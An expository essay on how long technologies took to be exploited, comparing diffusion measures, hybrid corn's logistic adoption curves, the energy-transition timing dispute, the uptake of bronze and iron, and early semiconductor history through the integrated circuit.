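# How long societies take to exploit new technologies, whether the time is shrinking, and what this means for forecasting

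## What is being timed when we say a technology was exploited

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new tool, material or method among those who could use it. Economists, sociologists and management scholars have studied it since the 1950s, and forecasters use their findings to judge how soon a recent invention will matter. But forecasters usually want to know something broader, the time to exploit, which runs from a technology's first working form to its general productive use. Many forecasts assume that this time has been shrinking for as long as people have made things, so the next technology will need less of it than the last.

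The length of a historical age named after a material is the time for which that material stayed dominant, not the time people took to exploit it. A material that people master in one century and then rely on for thirty more has a long age even though it took little time to exploit. One version of the assumption is that bronze took millennia to exploit, iron centuries and semiconductors decades. Published age lengths don't measure this, and they don't shrink steadily either. Zhang (2012), in *On Typical Materials Acting as the Dividing Standard of the Development Stages*, gives the Bronze Age about 1,900 years, the Iron Age about 3,300, the age of steel and cement 60 and the silicon age 40. The Iron Age is longer than the Bronze Age here because Zhang extends it to 1900. Doncaster, in *Archaeological ages*, whose timeline stops two thousand years ago, gives the Iron Age only about 700 years.

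A more recent version uses household goods. GlobeChart's *Adoption Curves of Major Technologies*, an unsigned web page, puts the telephone at 71 years from invention to half of US households, television at 26, the internet at 15 and smartphones at 8. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has built a general law on such comparisons. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that the time between major technical shifts was halving every decade, and that most forecasters go wrong by assuming that the current pace will continue. The adoption figures in a later article, Kurzweil (2006), imply a much slower trend. In those figures, the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population and the Web took seven years. The two inventions are more than a century apart, so the time halved about once every forty years. Kurzweil holds that the acceleration is itself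 speeding up, so the two rates need not conflict, but over forty years the first would cut a duration to a sixteenth and the second would cut it to a half.

Other writers time different things in the same history. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) charts the gaps between inventions, which ran to thousands of years before 1800 and are now very short. It suggests that if artificial intelligence comes to drive innovation, change that now takes decades could fit into a year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks looks at deployment instead. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do it, and that people make bad predictions by jumping from one time scale to another. These two views can both be right, because inventions can follow each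 other quickly even if each takes a long time to deploy.

### Four intervals, and the telephone in each

The time taken to exploit a technology can refer to four intervals. The gestation lag runs from invention to first commercial sale. The adoption lag runs from invention anywhere in the world to arrival in a given country. The growth duration is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use within a country. Reorganisation is the period in which firms rebuild their work around the technology, and it has no agreed end point. These intervals can't be added to get a total, because the adoption lag includes the gestation lag, and the growth duration leaves out most of the formative phase, the period of trials and small niche markets before rapid growth begins.

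The telephone had a very short gestation lag. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, and customers were leasing telephones the following year. Its adoption lag differs from country to country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which plots the diffusion of telephone lines among other technologies, finds that adoption lags at the 90th percentile of its estimates are ten times as long as those at the 10th. The popular figures for growth within the United States, Kurzweil's half century and GlobeChart's 71 years, both start from the invention and stop far below saturation, so neither measures how long growth took.

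Reorganisation took longest. Early telephone networks needed operators to connect each call by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of mechanical switching to March 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay largely to the way the business, from equipment to billing, had been organised around the operators' work, and to the poor returns from automating small exchanges.

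Americans therefore took one, 71 or 102 years to exploit the telephone, depending on where the count stops. One can object to 102 years because mechanical switching was a separate invention and people had used the telephone productively long before 1978. But one year is no better, and the history of the telephone doesn't determine where between the two the count should stop.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

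The growth duration is the most exactly defined of the four intervals, and hybrid corn is the standard example used to explain it. Hybrid seed comes from crossing inbred lines of maize. The plant breeder Donald Jones worked out a practical way to produce it, the double cross, in 1917–18. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, dates the first commercial sale to 1925, but Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, mentions some sales in Connecticut in 1920. The gestation lag is therefore either two years or seven, depending on which sale counts, even though the technology is well documented.

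Griliches, then a doctoral student in economics at Chicago, collected the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed, year by year, for 31 states and 132 smaller districts. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Other states started later and often moved more slowly, but almost everywhere the data had the same shape: a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. Griliches summarised each area with a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve:

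f(t) = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the level of use in year t, K is the ceiling at which use levels off, t0 is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Use grows in proportion to both its current level and the distance left to the ceiling. Growth is therefore slow at the start, when there are few users, and near the end, when few people are left to adopt the technology.

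The growth duration follows in a few steps. Write p for the fraction of the ceiling reached, f/K, and solve for time:

t = t0 + (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

At 10% of the ceiling, p/(1 − p) is 1/9. At 90% it is 9. Subtracting the earlier date from the later one gives

growth duration = (ln 9 − ln(1/9)) / k = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k

A technology with k = 0.16 per year therefore has a growth duration of 27.5 years. Griliches estimated a k of 1.02 for Iowa, which gives 4.3 years, and 0.51 for Alabama, which gives 8.6 years.

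A logistic curve never reaches zero, so Griliches had to choose a starting date for each area. He used the year in which adoption reached 10% of its ceiling, reasoning that farmers could by then buy good hybrid seed in commercial quantities. As a check, he found the year in which hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties in local trials. The two measures ranked the areas in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), with the 10% date coming about two years later on average. By the 10% measure, Iowa started in about 1936 and Georgia in 1948. Most of that gap arose because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good ones reached the South only in the mid-1940s. The twelve-year gap resembles an adoption lag within one country, and a single "time to adopt" for American farming would have combined it with the delay caused by farmers' own hesitation.

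The ceiling causes more trouble than the starting date, because nobody observes it until growth has stopped. Griliches estimated the ceiling, K, by trying different values until the data fell on a straight line on logistic graph paper, and put it at 60% of acreage in Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) reported that the level in the South was still changing and heading for 70 to 80%. Assuming too low a ceiling makes growth look faster than it is. If the true ceiling is 75% and the analyst assumes 60%, the measured growth duration is almost a quarter too short.

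A good fit also doesn't identify a cause. Griliches explained the differences between areas by profit: farmers switched sooner where hybrids added more bushels per acre and where farms had more acres of corn. Sutch disputes this for the early years, finding no clear economic advantage for hybrids in 1936. He credits a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head had founded the largest hybrid seed company, followed by the droughts of 1934 and 1936. Both explanations are compatible with the same curve. A forecaster who applies Iowa's k to another technology is assuming that the cause, whichever it was, also applies there.

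### Having a technology and using it

Griliches noted in 1960 that almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed on the first try. The share of farmers who had tried the seed therefore rose sooner than the share of corn acres planted with it. Similarly, two countries may both have telephones while one has many times more lines per person. Economists call measures like lines per person "intensity of use", and *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* finds an eightfold difference in intensity between the 90th and 10th percentiles of its estimates.

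The formula above is also limited when we measure how intensively people use a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) reports that diffusion measured this way does not follow a logistic curve. A plausible reason is that the share of farmers or households using a technology cannot pass 100%, whereas calls or electricity use per person can keep rising for generations. The growth duration suits measures of share but may mean little for measures of intensity.

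Iowa had almost finished switching to hybrid corn by 1940, but average US corn yields kept climbing, from about 25 bushels per acre before 1936 to 135 in 2000–2002. Sutch attributes the rise to hybrid seed, synthetic fertiliser and tractors together, and thinks it impossible to divide the credit among them. The later hybrids needed heavy fertiliser to reach their potential, and to plant more densely, farmers had to give up horses, which needed a wide path between rows. Feigenbaum and Gross cite hybrid corn as a technology that spread quickly because it did not require dramatic changes in farming. They are right about the first plantings, but Sutch's account better explains the full gain in yield, and it implies that American farmers were still exploiting hybrid corn decades after they adopted it.

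### How the end points can decide the answer

A forecaster who uses past durations needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases they consider comparable to the current one. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within that class. Hybrid corn in Iowa and dial telephones at AT&T would both fit a class of "twentieth-century American technologies", but the average of their durations would not describe either one.

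A 2016 dispute over the speed of energy transitions was about these choices. In *How long will it take?*, Benjamin Sovacool described the mainstream view that energy transitions take decades to centuries, then gave evidence that some had been much faster. His ten fast cases included bottled-gas stoves in Indonesia, nuclear power in France and Brazil's Flexfuel cars, which can run on ethanol. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that he had measured the fast cases differently from the slow ones.

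Their most technical complaint is about the end point. Sovacool stopped counting when a technology had 25% of its market, while the historical studies went on to 50%. Grubler and colleagues say that this halves the durations, so they double them to compensate. Leaving out two cases they consider incomparable, they get 6 to 32 years, against 47 to 69 years for twentieth-century transitions in western Europe. Doubling overcorrects, because Sovacool's cases start at 1%, as Grubler and colleagues themselves point out. On a logistic curve, doubling is correct for a count that starts at 10%, but from 1% the right factor is ln(99)/ln(33), or about 1.3, which gives roughly 4 to 21 years for the same cases. The end point therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference.

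The choice of what to count matters more. Flexfuel models made up about 90% of new car sales in Brazil by 2009, but in 2010 they were only 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. In the United States, every new car had a catalytic converter within a year of regulation requiring them, but it took 10 years for converters to reach 80% of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98%. Because sales change faster than fleets, anyone who compares recent sales with historical fleets will find acceleration whether or not adoption has sped up.

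Grubler and colleagues also object that most of Sovacool's cases come from countries that took up a technology after others had developed it, so the formative phase, which averaged 22 years across 16 energy technologies, had already happened elsewhere. They also object to the size of the systems being compared, because larger systems take longer to change. In the United States, the growth duration was 12 years for the replacement of steam locomotives, 54 for the rail network and 80 for transport infrastructure as a whole. The Soviet figures for locomotives and total infrastructure were almost identical, at 13 and 80 years, despite a very different economy.

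Grubler and colleagues want to know how long the whole world will take to change its energy system. For that question, these objections are strong and Sovacool's cases are a poor reference class. The cases are a much better reference class for a narrower question, such as how fast one country's households might switch to a stove already proven abroad. A government asking that should look at Indonesia, where the state handed out the stoves free and subsidised the gas, before it looks at the centuries-long history of coal.

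## Bronze and iron

The claim that people exploit each new material faster than the last takes its longest durations from bronze and iron and its shortest from semiconductors. Nobody knows who invented either metal, and there are no sales figures or counts of users. Archaeologists use objects from graves and settlements, furnace waste and a small number of clay tablets to estimate when people in a region first made a metal and when it became ordinary there. The time to exploit bronze or iron is the gap between these two estimates, and in many regions each is uncertain by a century or more.

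### Scarce tin and difficult iron

Bronze in this period usually means copper with about 10% tin. A smith melts the two metals together in a crucible and pours the liquid into a mould. The alloy is harder and more golden than copper and easier to cast, and hammering makes it harder still. Anyone who could cast copper had most of the skills needed, but tin was hard to get. Copper ore is fairly common across Eurasia, while the only tin deposits large enough to supply Europe and the Mediterranean in the second millennium BC lay in western and central Europe and in Central Asia, far from many of the societies that used bronze most.

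Some of the tin crossed Europe. *Did British tin make the European Bronze Age?* (2025), a summary in the archaeology journal Antiquity, describes how researchers traced tin ingots from three ships that sank off Israel around 1300 BC. The ingots contained more of the trace element indium than Spanish, Portuguese or French ores do. Their lead isotopes, which can be used to work out when an ore formed, gave an age of about 290 million years. That fits the granites of Cornwall and Devon in south-west Britain, more than 4,000 km from the wrecks. It is nearly 30 million years too young for the other European candidate, the Erzgebirge mountains on the German–Czech border.

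The researchers estimate the whole tin trade at 100 to 200 tonnes a year, but this is little better than a guess. Three well-studied copper mines would together have needed about 25 tonnes of tin a year if all their copper had gone into bronze, and archaeologists know of more than 100 copper mines from the period. The estimate is at least feasible, since Cornwall and Devon produced about 400 tonnes a year in AD 1200 using much the same methods, with about 6,000 mostly part-time workers.

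Iron ore is easy to find, but the metal is hard to extract. The earth's crust contains about a thousand times as much iron as copper. Early smelters packed ore and charcoal into a clay furnace and blew air in with bellows. The burning charcoal gave off carbon monoxide, which stripped the oxygen from the ore. At about 1,200°C the iron stayed solid while the waste rock melted into slag. This left a bloom, a spongy lump of iron with slag trapped inside. A smith had to hammer the bloom while it was red-hot, then reheat it and hammer it again.

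According to Liu and Wood's *Questioning Diversity (of Iron) in the Workplace* (2025), copper ore turns to metal with only one part of carbon monoxide to a thousand parts of carbon dioxide. Iron ore needs about five parts of carbon monoxide to one of carbon dioxide, and smelters had to maintain that mixture throughout the smelt with no way of measuring it.

Even a successful smelt produced a metal softer than good bronze. On the Brinell scale, which measures resistance to denting, Liu and Wood quote 100 for bloomery iron, 228 for hammered bronze and 246 or more for forged iron. Forged iron is hard mainly because it absorbs carbon from hot charcoal and becomes steel. Improving on bronze therefore required both a good smelter and a good blacksmith, and even then the gain was small.

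### Three thousand years of bronze, or a hundred

Archaeologists divide the uptake of tin-bronze into four phases: rare occurrences, use for selected kinds of object, widespread use alongside arsenical copper (copper hardened with arsenic), and full adoption. Rare tin-bronze objects appear in the Balkans around 4650 BC. From about 3000 BC, people in West Asia regularly used tin-bronze for certain kinds of object. By about 2200 BC, it made up up to half of the excavated metalwork in some parts of the region. Britain switched all its metalwork to tin-bronze in about 2200–2100 BC. Scandinavia and central Europe had followed by about 1800 BC, and southern Iberia, the Aegean and Egypt by about 1500–1300 BC.

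Bronze took 1,500 to 1,700 years to go from regular use in West Asia to full adoption in Egypt. This is a better estimate of how long bronze took once people were making it on purpose than the more than 3,000 years obtained by counting from the Balkan objects. The makers of those objects may have smelted an ore that happened to contain both copper and tin, and regular use did not begin until 1,650 years later, in a different region.

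Britain adopted bronze much faster. In 2200 BC very few metal objects in Europe contained tin, and those that did usually had less than 5%. A century later British smiths were using bronze with about 10% tin for everything they had previously made from copper.

People in south-west Britain probably found tin while looking for gold. Migrants from continental Europe had brought copper and gold working to Britain around 2400 BC. In the south-west, gold and tin ore can lie in the same river gravels, and because both are heavy, anyone who washes the gravel for gold also collects tin ore. At Sennen in Cornwall, at a site dating from about 2400–2100 BC, archaeologists found stone tools with patches of tin on them and wear consistent with crushing ore. This is the earliest evidence of tin working in Europe. Once people recognised the ore, they could dig it out of many valleys without needing hard-rock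 mines or distant suppliers.

British smiths may also have had fewer established practices to give up. Metalworking in Britain was only two or three centuries old, whereas West Asian smiths had been using arsenical copper for much longer.

Local tin can't be the whole explanation. Iberia has tin too, and smiths there switched centuries after the British. West Asian societies used a good deal of bronze even though the region had only small tin deposits. The figure of a century is also approximate. A single radiocarbon date often has a range that wide, so the switch could have taken anywhere from two generations to six.

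### Why iron stayed rare for so long

The oldest known iron objects are beads from graves at Gerzeh in Egypt, dating from about 3400–3100 BC. Their makers hammered them out of meteorites, which contain metallic iron, so the beads are not evidence of smelting. People probably first smelted iron in Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, soon after 2000 BC. Merchants' tablets from Kanesh, a trading colony there, record small amounts of iron at up to 40 times the price of silver. The oldest known waste from ironworking, a corroded lump about 3 cm across from the Anatolian site of Kaman-Kalehöyük, dates from the same period if its excavators have assigned it to the right layer. Iron objects became more common from about 1200 BC, and by about 600 BC people across the Near East used iron widely.

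The delay was a formative phase of 800 to 1,000 years, not a gestation lag, because merchants were already trading iron at the start.

One possible reason is that the first smelted iron was made by accident during copper smelting. Copper ores often contain iron, and smelters sometimes added iron oxide as a flux, a material that helps the waste rock melt and separate from the metal. In some furnaces, part of this iron also turned to metal, and raw copper ingots can contain more than 20% iron. If this was the only source, usable iron would have stayed rare until someone learned to smelt iron ore deliberately.

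Recent work makes it more plausible that copper smelters invented iron smelting. Cranfield University's *How a 3000 year old copper smelting site could be key to understanding the origins of iron* reports a new analysis of Kvemo Bolnisi, a workshop in southern Georgia. In the 1950s its excavators found piles of haematite, an iron oxide, along with slag, and concluded that they had an early iron smelter. The new analysis found that the workers were smelting copper and adding the haematite as a flux, so they must have recognised iron oxide as a separate material and tried it out in their furnaces. The workshop is too recent to be where iron smelting began, because it is about 3,000 years old and people in Anatolia had probably been smelting iron for nearly a thousand years by then.

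Robert Downes of Oxford University argues, according to the news site The Debrief, that increasingly complex copper smelting inadvertently produced small amounts of iron. This iron was hard to make useful because, although smelters can remove iron from copper fairly easily, removing copper from iron is very hard. Researchers once thought that some iron objects from the copper mines at Timna, in southern Israel, were such by-products, but later analysis refuted this. Better examples may have rusted away. Iron in soil loses about 4 micrometres of its surface a year, or 12 mm in 3,000 years, so small pieces rarely survive.

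A second possibility is that people were smelting iron on purpose but could make only small blooms, which they had to forge together to make anything large. If buyers were paying 40 times the price of silver for iron and smelters still produced very little, they probably couldn't produce more. In the thirteenth century BC, an Assyrian king asked the Hittite king Hattušili III, who ruled much of Anatolia, for good iron. Hattušili wrote back that his store had run out and that it was a bad time to make more, and he sent a single blade in the meantime. Liu and Wood also mention a lump of useless iron sulphide from the Hittite capital, probably the result of a failed smelt in the fourteenth century BC. However, Hittite texts describe an iron basin weighing 45 kg, so someone could obtain iron in quantity by then. The idea is hard to test because archaeologists have found no substantial remains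 of iron-smelting furnaces or slag in the Middle East from before 1000 BC.

The evidence has gone against the theory, held by many archaeologists for about twenty years, that a shortage of tin ended the delay. According to the theory, smiths lost their supplies of tin and copper when palaces and trade networks around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed soon after 1200 BC, and so had to turn to iron. *The Transition from Bronze to Iron in Canaan* (Yahalom-Mack and Eliyahu-Behar, 2015) reports an analysis of 95 copper-based objects from what is now Israel and its surroundings. Their average tin content stayed at 5–6% throughout the transition. Copper was plentiful too, because the mines of the Arabah valley, south of the Dead Sea, flourished between the eleventh and ninth centuries BC.

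The archaeologist James Muhly, who had supported the shortage theory, later argued against it. Supporters had cited a tablet from Pylos in Greece that seemed to record officials collecting temple bronze to make weapons. Muhly read "temple bronze" as "ship copper", which would make the tablet evidence that the copper trade was still running. Brief shortages may have occurred without leaving a trace, but they would hardly explain a change that took centuries.

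Smiths also probably did not switch because they had learned to make iron harder than bronze. Yahalom-Mack and Eliyahu-Behar examined 60 iron objects from the period of the transition. All but three contained enough carbon to count as steel, but the amount varied widely and did not improve over time. Only two or three showed possible signs of quenching, the sudden cooling that makes steel much harder than bronze. Quenching may have been more common than this suggests, because corrosion had usually destroyed the objects' surfaces. Even so, if better steel had caused the switch, the later objects should have been better than the earlier ones.

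### Who made iron in Canaan

The organisation of metalworking might explain the timing if tin and hardness don't. In the eleventh century BC, bronzesmiths in Canaan worked mostly in and between ordinary houses. Yahalom-Mack and Eliyahu-Behar found that ironworking in the tenth and ninth centuries often took place near palaces and other public buildings. At Hazor, iron slag lay above the remains of a bronze workshop. They conclude that new town administrations decided to produce iron because the ore was cheap and they could control every step from smelting to forging. A bronzesmith already had charcoal, bellows and a hearth that was nearly hot enough, but he didn't know how to turn ore into metal, because specialists near the mines smelted the copper.

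The evidence for an official decision is indirect, since a workshop beside a palace did not necessarily belong to it. But the timing is consistent with such a decision, and so is the growing share of iron weapons as the Assyrian empire became a threat in the eighth century.

Canaan is also one of the few ancient cases where we can measure the spread of a metal. Iron accounted for about 13% of tools and weapons in the late twelfth and eleventh centuries BC. Its share reached about 40% early in the next period, roughly the tenth century, and averaged more than 60% over the whole period. It passed 80% in the eighth century, then fell below 70% after the Assyrian conquest. Over 80% of jewellery, however, remained bronze throughout.

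These figures allow a rough growth duration. Suppose that the ceiling was 80%, and that the 13% and 40% figures belong to the middle of their periods, in about 1065 and 950 BC. Iron then went from 16% to 50% of its ceiling in 115 years. On a logistic curve,

k = [ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.1625/0.8375)] / 115 ≈ 0.014 per year

and the growth duration, 4.39/k, is about 310 years. Hybrid corn in Iowa took 4.3. If the two dates were really 50 years closer together, iron's growth duration would be about 170 years, and if they were 50 years further apart it would be about 440. Mistakes of that size are possible, because archaeologists still use two competing chronologies for these centuries. The counts themselves are also biased, since people melted down old bronze and reused it, while discarded iron rusted.

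Iron made up a larger share of the metal in new towns than in old ones, which the averages don't show. At settlements founded in the early tenth century or slightly before, such as Arad and Khirbet Qeiyafa, iron was the main metal from the start. At Megiddo, where bronzesmiths had worked for centuries, its share was smaller. Britain and West Asia differed in a similar way in their uptake of bronze. This pattern suggests that an established craft can slow the adoption of its replacement, even when the same craftsmen take up both.

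The social setting was different elsewhere. Egyptians were among the first to handle meteoritic iron and had close contact with Canaan, but they did not use iron tools in large numbers until the seventh century BC. On the south-eastern coast of the Black Sea, people produced copper at many small, scattered sites, with no sign of central control. Erb-Satullo (2015) finds in *Applying Innovation Diffusion Theory to Archaeology* that when iron appeared there, smiths made it with great skill and people used it in visible ways. He argues that an innovation's visibility and its fit with existing habits explain this pattern better than any mechanical advantage.

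Social explanations like these fit each region well in hindsight. They are less useful for prediction, because they attribute the same result to small new states in Canaan and to an expanding empire in Assyria. Most likely, technical limits kept iron rare before about 1200 BC, when even kings had trouble getting it. After that, differences in organisation probably explain more of why some regions adopted it centuries before others.

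### China's cast iron

Chinese ironworkers made cast iron instead. If a furnace burns more charcoal and gets hotter, the iron absorbs enough carbon to melt, and the smelter can pour it into moulds. Founders can make many identical objects this way, without a blacksmith hammering each one. But cast iron is brittle, so to make a tough tool the ironworkers had to remove carbon, either by heating the finished casting for a long time or by refining the metal before use.

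Bloomery smelting probably reached China from the Near East, and people in central China were using it by the eighth century BC. The first cast iron there dates from the same century. By the sixth or fifth century BC, China had an industry making everyday tools from cast iron, and bloomery iron then almost disappeared from central China. European smelters kept making blooms until the blast furnace came into use around the fourteenth century AD.

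Liu and Wood argue that the limits of furnaces explain little of this gap of nearly two thousand years. Bloomery furnaces sometimes produce cast iron by accident, and archaeologists have found a lump of it in a fifth-century BC layer in northern Greece. European smelters seem to have treated it as waste and thrown it back into the next smelt. At Llwyn Du in Wales, where smelters carried out an estimated 14,000 smelts in the fourteenth century AD, archaeologists recovered only a few lumps of discarded metal.

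China had a use for cast iron because its large bronze industry already depended on casting. The foundries had skilled mould-makers, a division of labour, and kilns that ran at about the temperatures needed to make cast iron less brittle. Chinese rulers could also pay for large-scale production. In the West, ironworking suited independent blacksmiths, who needed only a hearth and an anvil and had no reason to invest in a foundry. Later decisions reinforced the difference, including the Han dynasty's creation of an imperial monopoly on cast iron in 117 BC.

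Part of this is conjecture, because nobody has found a Chinese bloomery furnace from before the Han dynasty, so there is no direct evidence of the step from one kind of furnace to the other. The European date is also disputed. Some researchers date deliberate cast-iron production in Sweden to the twelfth century, and it may have taken place at a site in northern Italy between AD 410 and 600. Counting from the Italian site would cut the gap to about a thousand years. Even then, Europe took far longer than China to turn cast iron from an occasional by-product into an industry.

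### Regions compared with metals

The table sets the main durations side by side.

| Case | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze, West Asia to Egypt | Regular use, c. 3000 BC | Full adoption in the Aegean and Egypt, c. 1500–1300 BC | 1,500–1,700 |
| Bronze, Britain | First metalworking, c. 2400 BC | Full adoption, c. 2200–2100 BC | 200–300 |
| Iron, Near East | First smelting, c. 2000 BC | Wide use, c. 600 BC | 1,400 |
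| Iron, Anatolia | First smelting, c. 2000 BC | Extensive use at the city of Gordion, ninth century BC | 1,100–1,200 |
| Iron, Canaan | First practical tools and weapons, late twelfth century BC | Most tools and weapons, ninth century BC | 200–350 |
| Iron, central China | First local smelting, eighth century BC | Cast-iron industry, sixth to fifth centuries BC | 100–400 |

Over the wider region, bronze took only 100 to 300 years longer than iron. But Anatolia took at least 750 years longer than Canaan to exploit the same metal, and bronze took at least 1,200 years longer to become standard from West Asia to Egypt than within Britain. A forecaster would have learned less from knowing which metal people were adopting than from knowing where they lived and what they already made.

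Bronze still appears to have taken millennia and iron only centuries if the two are counted from different stages of development. Bronze took more than 3,000 years counted from the Balkan objects of 4650 BC, and iron took about 600 counted from its expansion around 1200 BC. The first figure includes the whole formative phase of bronze, but the second leaves out nearly all of iron's.

The short durations need similar caution because Canaan and China took up iron after people elsewhere had spent centuries learning to smelt it, and Britain took up bronze long after West Asia. Grubler and colleagues raised the same objection to citing fast energy transitions in countries that adopted a proven technology. Such durations help estimate how quickly the next adopter might move, but they are a poor guide to how long a new material takes to first become useful.

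### Mistaken finds and earlier dates

Several supposed landmarks in the history of iron have turned out to be mistakes. An iron pick from Mount Adir, in northern Israel, was for years among the best evidence that smiths could harden steel in the twelfth century BC. Yahalom-Mack and Eliyahu-Behar report that a radiocarbon test dated it to the second century BC, although a conservation treatment may have affected the result. An eighteenth-century BC tablet from Alalakh, near the Syrian coast, seemed to mention 400 iron weapons, but the text was broken and a scholar had guessed the word "iron". On the eastern Black Sea coast, Soviet-era archaeologists reported iron-smelting sites as old as the early second millennium BC. A later survey found that these sites had produced copper, and that the region's earliest iron smelters operated more than a thousand years after the claimed date. These mistakes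 made early ironworking look more advanced than it was, which made its slow spread seem more puzzling.

Some of the dating is circular. In the Caucasus, archaeologists often judge the age of a grave partly by how much iron it contains. A chart based on such graves will show iron becoming more common over time whether or not it did.

The largest revision may come from southern India. *Antiquity of Iron*, a report from Tamil Nadu's state archaeology department, presents dates that would put iron there more than a thousand years before the first smelting in Anatolia. BBC's *Did Iron Age 'begin' in India?* gives the range as 3345–2953 BC for iron objects from six sites. Iron from some of the 27 or more sites in other Indian states had already been dated to about 4,200 years ago.

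The new dates are not secure. Archaeology Magazine's *Where Did the Iron Age Begin* (2025) explains that laboratories dated charcoal and pottery found with the iron at the burial site of Sivagalai, not the iron itself. Charcoal can be much older than the burial where it is found. P. Morthekai, a physicist who led one of the dating teams, told the Indian newspaper The Telegraph that the dates were provisional. K. Rajan, a co-author of the report, told the BBC that the finds make Indian iron about 400 years older than earlier digs had shown, which implies a date of about 2600 BC rather than 3345 BC. The archaeologist Katragadda Paddayya told the BBC that researchers still need to identify where iron production began.

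If the earliest Indian date marks the beginning of smelting, iron came into wide use in the Near East about 2,700 years after its invention. If smelting began in 2600 BC, the delay was about 2,000 years. Either delay would make iron slower to exploit than bronze, counting from when bronze was in regular use in West Asia. But Parth Chauhan, another archaeologist who spoke to the BBC, thinks iron technology probably emerged independently in several regions. In that case the Near Eastern delay is still 1,400 years, and India's has to be calculated separately.

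## Semiconductors, and the three materials compared

A semiconductor is a material, such as silicon or germanium, that conducts electricity better than an insulator but worse than a metal. How well it conducts depends on heat, light, voltage and traces of impurity, so engineers can use it to control a current. A semiconductor rectifier lets current through in only one direction. A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can work as an amplifier or a switch. Hoeren, Guadagno and Wunsch-Vincent (2015), in *Breakthrough Technologies*, count vacuum tubes as semiconductors. This is a mistake, because the current in a tube crosses a vacuum, and tubes were the main technology that semiconductors had to replace.

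### From the rectifier to the transistor

In 1874 the German physicist Ferdinand Braun noticed that current flowed in only one direction between a thin metal wire and a crystal of galena, a lead ore. According to the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Diode?*, he demonstrated the device in Leipzig in 1876, but it had no useful application until radio arrived in the early 1900s, about thirty years after his discovery. A radio signal is an alternating current, and a simple receiver could use Braun's device to rectify it, which has to happen before headphones can turn it into sound.

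Crystal detectors for radios were the first semiconductor devices on the market. They worked erratically because natural crystals are impure and uneven, so listeners had to move a fine wire, the "cat's whisker", around the surface until it touched a good spot. The crystals also couldn't amplify a signal, whereas the triode, a vacuum tube that Lee De Forest invented in 1906, could. Tubes replaced crystals in most radios, which the Computer History Museum attributes to the tubes' more predictable behaviour.

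Physicists could not explain why some crystals worked better than others until 1931, when Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics to explain semiconductors. Electrons in a solid can have energies only within certain bands, which are separated by gaps. In an insulator, the electrons fill one band completely and the gap to the next is too wide for them to cross. In a semiconductor the gap is narrow enough for heat to lift some electrons across it. Impurities can add electrons, or leave vacancies that also carry current. Even a few impurity atoms per million can greatly change how well a crystal conducts, which is why impure crystals had behaved so unpredictably. According to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline*, three other physicists independently explained rectification in 1938.

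Semiconductor theory was no use without pure material. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a semiconductor amplifier in the 1920s, and people kept trying to build such a device through the 1930s without success. Wartime radar receivers then worked at higher frequencies than tube rectifiers could handle, so manufacturers made millions of rectifiers from silicon and germanium. The Computer History Museum (2016) credits this experience with producing the high-purity materials that the first transistor needed.

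AT&T wanted a new device for its telephone exchanges, which relied on electromechanical switches called relays. According to Langlois (2019), in *Computers and Semiconductors*, Mervin Kelly, research director at the company's Bell Labs, argued in the 1930s that relays would not cope with the growth in calls. In the summer of 1945 Kelly set up a group to study semiconductors. Ross (1997), a former president of Bell Labs, recalls that the group's long-term goal was a solid device that could replace both the tube and the relay.

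Two members of the group, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, made a working germanium transistor in December 1947. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently made one in France soon afterwards. The two teams probably succeeded so close together because the theory and the pure germanium had only recently become available.

### From the transistor to the home computer

AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, began commercial production in 1951, so the transistor's gestation lag was about four years. Output was small at first, with all American manufacturers together making about 8,400 transistors a month in 1952. The original design used fine wires pressed against germanium, and factories struggled to make any two alike. General Electric's alloy-junction transistor, also from 1952, had metal melted into the germanium instead, and manufacturers could mass-produce it consistently.

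The next obstacle was cost. In late 1953 the best transistors cost about $8 each, while an equivalent tube cost $1. Only buyers who needed small size and low power, such as the armed forces and makers of hearing aids, would pay the difference. The first transistor radio went on sale in 1954. In 1955, American factories had the capacity to make about 15 million transistors but sold only 1.25 million. In a British handbook of 1954, M. G. Say and E. Molloy reported a general opinion that transistors would displace tubes only in special cases. That view was reasonable at 1954 prices, but the average price of a germanium transistor fell to $1.85 by 1957 and $0.82 by 1962.

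Germanium transistors also stopped working at about 80°C, which ruled out many military uses. Silicon tolerates more heat but is harder to purify and process. Engineers at Texas Instruments made their first silicon transistor in April 1954, using high-purity silicon from DuPont. A month later, according to the Computer History Museum's *1954*, they caused a sensation by announcing that silicon transistors were already on sale. Silicon transistors cost more than germanium ones until 1968.

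As equipment became more complex, workers had to connect hundreds of separate transistors, and a single bad connection could stop the whole system. An integrated circuit avoids this problem by putting all the components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild, a young Californian company, filed a patent for a version that factories could make in volume.

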